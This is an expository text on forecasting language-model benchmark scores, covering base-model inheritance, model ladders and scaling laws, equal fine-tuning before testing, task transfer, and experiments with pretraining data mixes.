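How much a model inherits from its base model differs between skills. *PhyloLM* lists scores for seven descendants of Mistral 7B, which range from 55% to 64% on MMLU but from 14% to 61% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Knowing the base model would therefore help predict their MMLU scores well but their GSM8K scores poorly. Even on MMLU, a model can score far from its base model. Orca 2 7B scores 56%, compared with 44% for its base model, Llama 2 7B.

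A researcher can separate the two influences by giving each base model its own term, much as Sloth does for families, or by comparing only models with the same base. Both methods require knowing each model's base, and a model's name can be misleading. Some TigerBot models were built on Llama 2 and others on Bloom, so leaving out the TigerBot family would keep models related to both groups in the fit. Leaving out Llama 2 by name would likewise keep some of the models built on it.

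The similarity measure may help to find such relatives. Yax and colleagues reconstructed the correct family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants from the models' outputs, using mathematical text. With code, they recovered the same branches but misplaced the root. The method is less reliable for models behind a chat interface, because the interface adds hidden text to the prompt. Mistral 7B accessed through a chat interface did not look closely related to Mistral 7B accessed directly.

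### How much accuracy a new family costs

How much worse predictions are for a left-out family depends mainly on what the forecaster knows about it. With the models' answers to a tenth of the target benchmark, the best method did about 1% worse and the worst about 20% worse. With scores on five other benchmarks, the change in error ranged from −17% to +48%, with a median increase of 7%. When only one small model in the family has been tested, or the family has no scores, the studies do not compare the errors with those for families included in the fit.

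The average loss in fit from leaving a family out is also a poor guide to the next family. The ten families of embedding models have a mean R² of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the next family resembles a random draw from the same population, a 95% prediction interval for its R² runs from about 0.19 to the maximum of 1. For the eight MMLU families, the interval starts at about 0.78. These intervals are rough because the families are not a random sample, and the R² of a family trained with a new method could fall outside them.

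Forecasters should test one member of the new family on the target benchmark if they can, because the result shows whether the family is unusually good or bad at that task.

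## Experiments that control how models are trained

Public models differ in many ways. If a 2026 model beats a 2024 model by 15 points on a mathematics test, it probably also has more parameters, more training text, more mathematics in that text and more practice at answering test questions. We can't separate their effects using a score table, because these factors tend to rise together. In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves, changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. If the scores then differ by more than the noise between runs, the change caused the difference.

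Forecasters need this kind of evidence most when developers change their methods, as they did with the first reasoning models.

### Model ladders

The simplest design keeps the training recipe fixed and varies only model size and the amount of training text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute needed for the two target models.

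The forecast has two steps. One formula predicts the task loss L, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and another converts the loss into accuracy:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

accuracy = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would have. In the second formula, b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a is the most that training can add to that accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. The researchers estimate all the constants from the ladder models.

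An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. Suppose a task has four options, so that b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and the curve has a steepness of 10. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both target models. The prompts contained five solved examples, so these are few-shot results. The errors were largest on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, which all test school science. Tasks with larger errors tended to have scores that fluctuated more during training, so some of the error may be noise in the accuracy being predicted.

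The successful tests compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. The method failed with the more common question format, in which the model is given all the options and picks a letter, because small models can't yet do this reliably. The ladder also covers only one training recipe, so it can't forecast another developer's models without something like the family-specific scaling laws described earlier.

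Later work suggests that these four tasks were favourable cases. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with training loss. After a suitable transformation, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. A more flexible curve might fit some of the other cases, but a forecaster would need to know its shape before training the large model.

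Poorly trained small models are another source of error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could not detect a scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

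Good training settings are rarer for small models. About 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. The chance that at least one of four random settings is good is therefore 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. If an experiment trains a series of models of increasing size and tries too few settings for the smallest ones, those models will look worse than they should, and the experiment will exaggerate how much size helps.

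Lourie and colleagues also rely on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if their size and architecture differ. The pretraining data are the same within a ladder but not across public models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can't retrain every public model from scratch, but they can give them all the same final stage of training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know why newer models scored higher than older ones trained with as much compute.

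Their hypothesis was that newer models had practised the kind of task in the test, not that they had seen the actual questions. From late 2023, some developers began to include question-and-answer data in pretraining, or to choose pretraining data by how much they raised benchmark scores. The researchers therefore compared models trained before and after November 2023, using the formula

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer

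where C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and "newer" is 1 for models trained after the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The value of θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, both with five solved examples in the prompt.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In a more detailed version of the regression, the lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A lead of 6 points on GSM8K is still compatible with the data, so the evidence for equality is much stronger on MMLU.

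Two further experiments support the explanation:

- **Creating the lead.** Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by about as much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the lead.
- **Changing the format.** Newer models had no clear lead on ARC-Challenge or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. A large lead appeared when models had to pick a letter. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they dropped the letters.

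For the same compute, the newer models therefore seem to be better at multiple-choice tests without having more knowledge. Contamination is a less likely explanation, because memorised answers would probably help in both formats.

The same tuning worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The middle column gives the newer models' original lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models.

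| Benchmark | Original lead | Share of the lead removed by tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15% | About all |
| GSM8K | 25% | About all |
| GPQA | 15% | About all |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 12% | About all |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10% | 40% |
| MATH, hardest level | 10% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14% | 19% |

Part of the reason may be that MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' lead after tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the newer models may also be better in ways that the tuning doesn't provide.

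Fine-tuning also explains why model ladders fail on letter questions. Older models start to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² training operations, five times what the largest ladder model used. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, within the ladder's range. A developer could fine-tune the ladder models and forecast from them, but the forecast would be for a large model that had also been fine-tuned.

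### Capability numbers from untuned scores

A capability estimate based on ordinary scores reflects both ability and preparation for the tests. Suppose two models have the same ability, but one has practised multiple-choice questions, which adds 1 to its log-odds on every multiple-choice test. On such tests of average difficulty, the unpractised model scores 50% and the practised one 73%. An index that uses only multiple-choice tests will place the practised model one unit higher.

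This number still correctly predicts that the practised model will again score 73% on another multiple-choice test. It also predicts 73% on a test where models write their own answers, but the practised model scores 50%. If a user fine-tunes both models for a task, the index wrongly predicts that the practised one will do better.

Preparation is therefore useful for forecasting a released model's zero-shot accuracy, provided the new task resembles the tests in the index, but misleading for choosing a model to fine-tune. After equal tuning, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

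#### Equal tuning on 24 benchmarks

If models are prepared to different degrees for different benchmarks, equalising that preparation should make the benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models from six families, with at most 14 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks and used only zero-shot prompts.

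| | As released | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance in the first principal component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance in the first principal component, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

A τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%, so the error from predicting scores with one number would be about a third smaller. This estimate is in-sample, and the study doesn't report point errors for models or benchmarks left out of the fit.

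Some of the extra dimensions in ordinary score tables may therefore reflect what models were trained on. Tuning could also raise agreement just by lifting weak models above chance, because the order of models that score near chance is mostly noise.

Another result suggests that tuning reveals differences that already exist. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before this tuning, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, the average τ between the ranking on this measure and the benchmark rankings after tuning was 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models it was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

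#### Tuning without a training set

The result of equal tuning depends on the data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on different sets of 1,000 solutions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. The paper proposes a method that needs only one solved question. It trains the model first on that question, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that agree with the model's own majority vote.

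They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead nearly vanished once all the models had received the same practice. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in test set-up, because the published scores came from separate papers. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so familiarity with the task does not explain every gain from tuning.

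Equal tuning might also change what developers aim for. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, proves that under mild conditions equal tuning leads to a single stable outcome in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its training.

### Do gains on one task carry over to others?

Experiments that train models on one subject and test them on another give direct evidence about whether benchmarks reflect one shared ability or many separate efforts. The results so far depend on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models that did well in mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other areas.

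Those models differed in many ways, so the study added a controlled comparison that used only mathematics problems for training. The gains carried over to other subjects with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, but not with supervised tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions.

The difference between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning matters when a capability number is used for forecasting. Suppose two of the five benchmarks in an index are mathematical, and supervised tuning raises both by 20 points without affecting the rest. The average rises by 8 points, and the forecast for a history test might rise with it, although the model is no better at history. After reinforcement learning, a higher forecast might be justified.

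Transfer from one kind of pretraining data can depend on the other data in the mix. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) kept 70% of the training data fixed and varied the other 30%. On 14 of the 27 tasks, performance changed detectably with the amount of training data for that task. The tasks that models learned most easily were not necessarily the ones that helped most with programming.

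The best result on the programming test HumanEval came from filling three quarters of the variable part of the training mix with data close to the target and one quarter with artificial exercises. Filling it entirely with exercises gave a worse result than using none. The effect of the exercises therefore depended on their share of the mix, even for one model and one test. The score was the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts, a much more lenient measure than ordinary accuracy. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score about 64%.

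### From small experiments to large models

Experiments on pretraining data mostly use small models because each comparison requires new training runs. *DataDecide* (2025) compares an unusually wide range, with 25 collections of training text and 14 model sizes, but its largest model has only 1 billion parameters. It tests how well results from smaller models can predict which collection will be best at that size. Predicting the best collection took much less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and was hard at every scale for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense.

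Choosing the better of two collections is also easier than forecasting accuracy, because an offset that affects both equally doesn't change the choice.

Even the choice of data mix can be wrong at a larger scale. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) studies one cause, using models with 124 million and 757 million parameters. High-quality text is scarce, so a long training run repeats it more often than a short trial does. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of such text and makes it 20% of the mix. A trial of 500 million tokens uses the text once, but a full run of 3.79 billion tokens uses it about 7.6 times, and the repeated text is probably less useful. The developer can match this repetition in the trial by using only about 13 million of those tokens.

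Running many small experiments at once would show how far such results depend on the training recipe. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments in a single training run to save money, and checks whether they affect each other. But these experiments share one starting point and one general data mix, so they can't represent the range of recipes that different developers use.

Equal tuning can be used on larger models, but developers of the strongest models often don't let outsiders fine-tune them, and many newer benchmarks have no training set. A forecaster can still test a closed model on the same questions in two formats, as in the MMLU experiment. If the model's lead over other models depends on the format, its capability number is a poor guide to its accuracy on tasks that look different.
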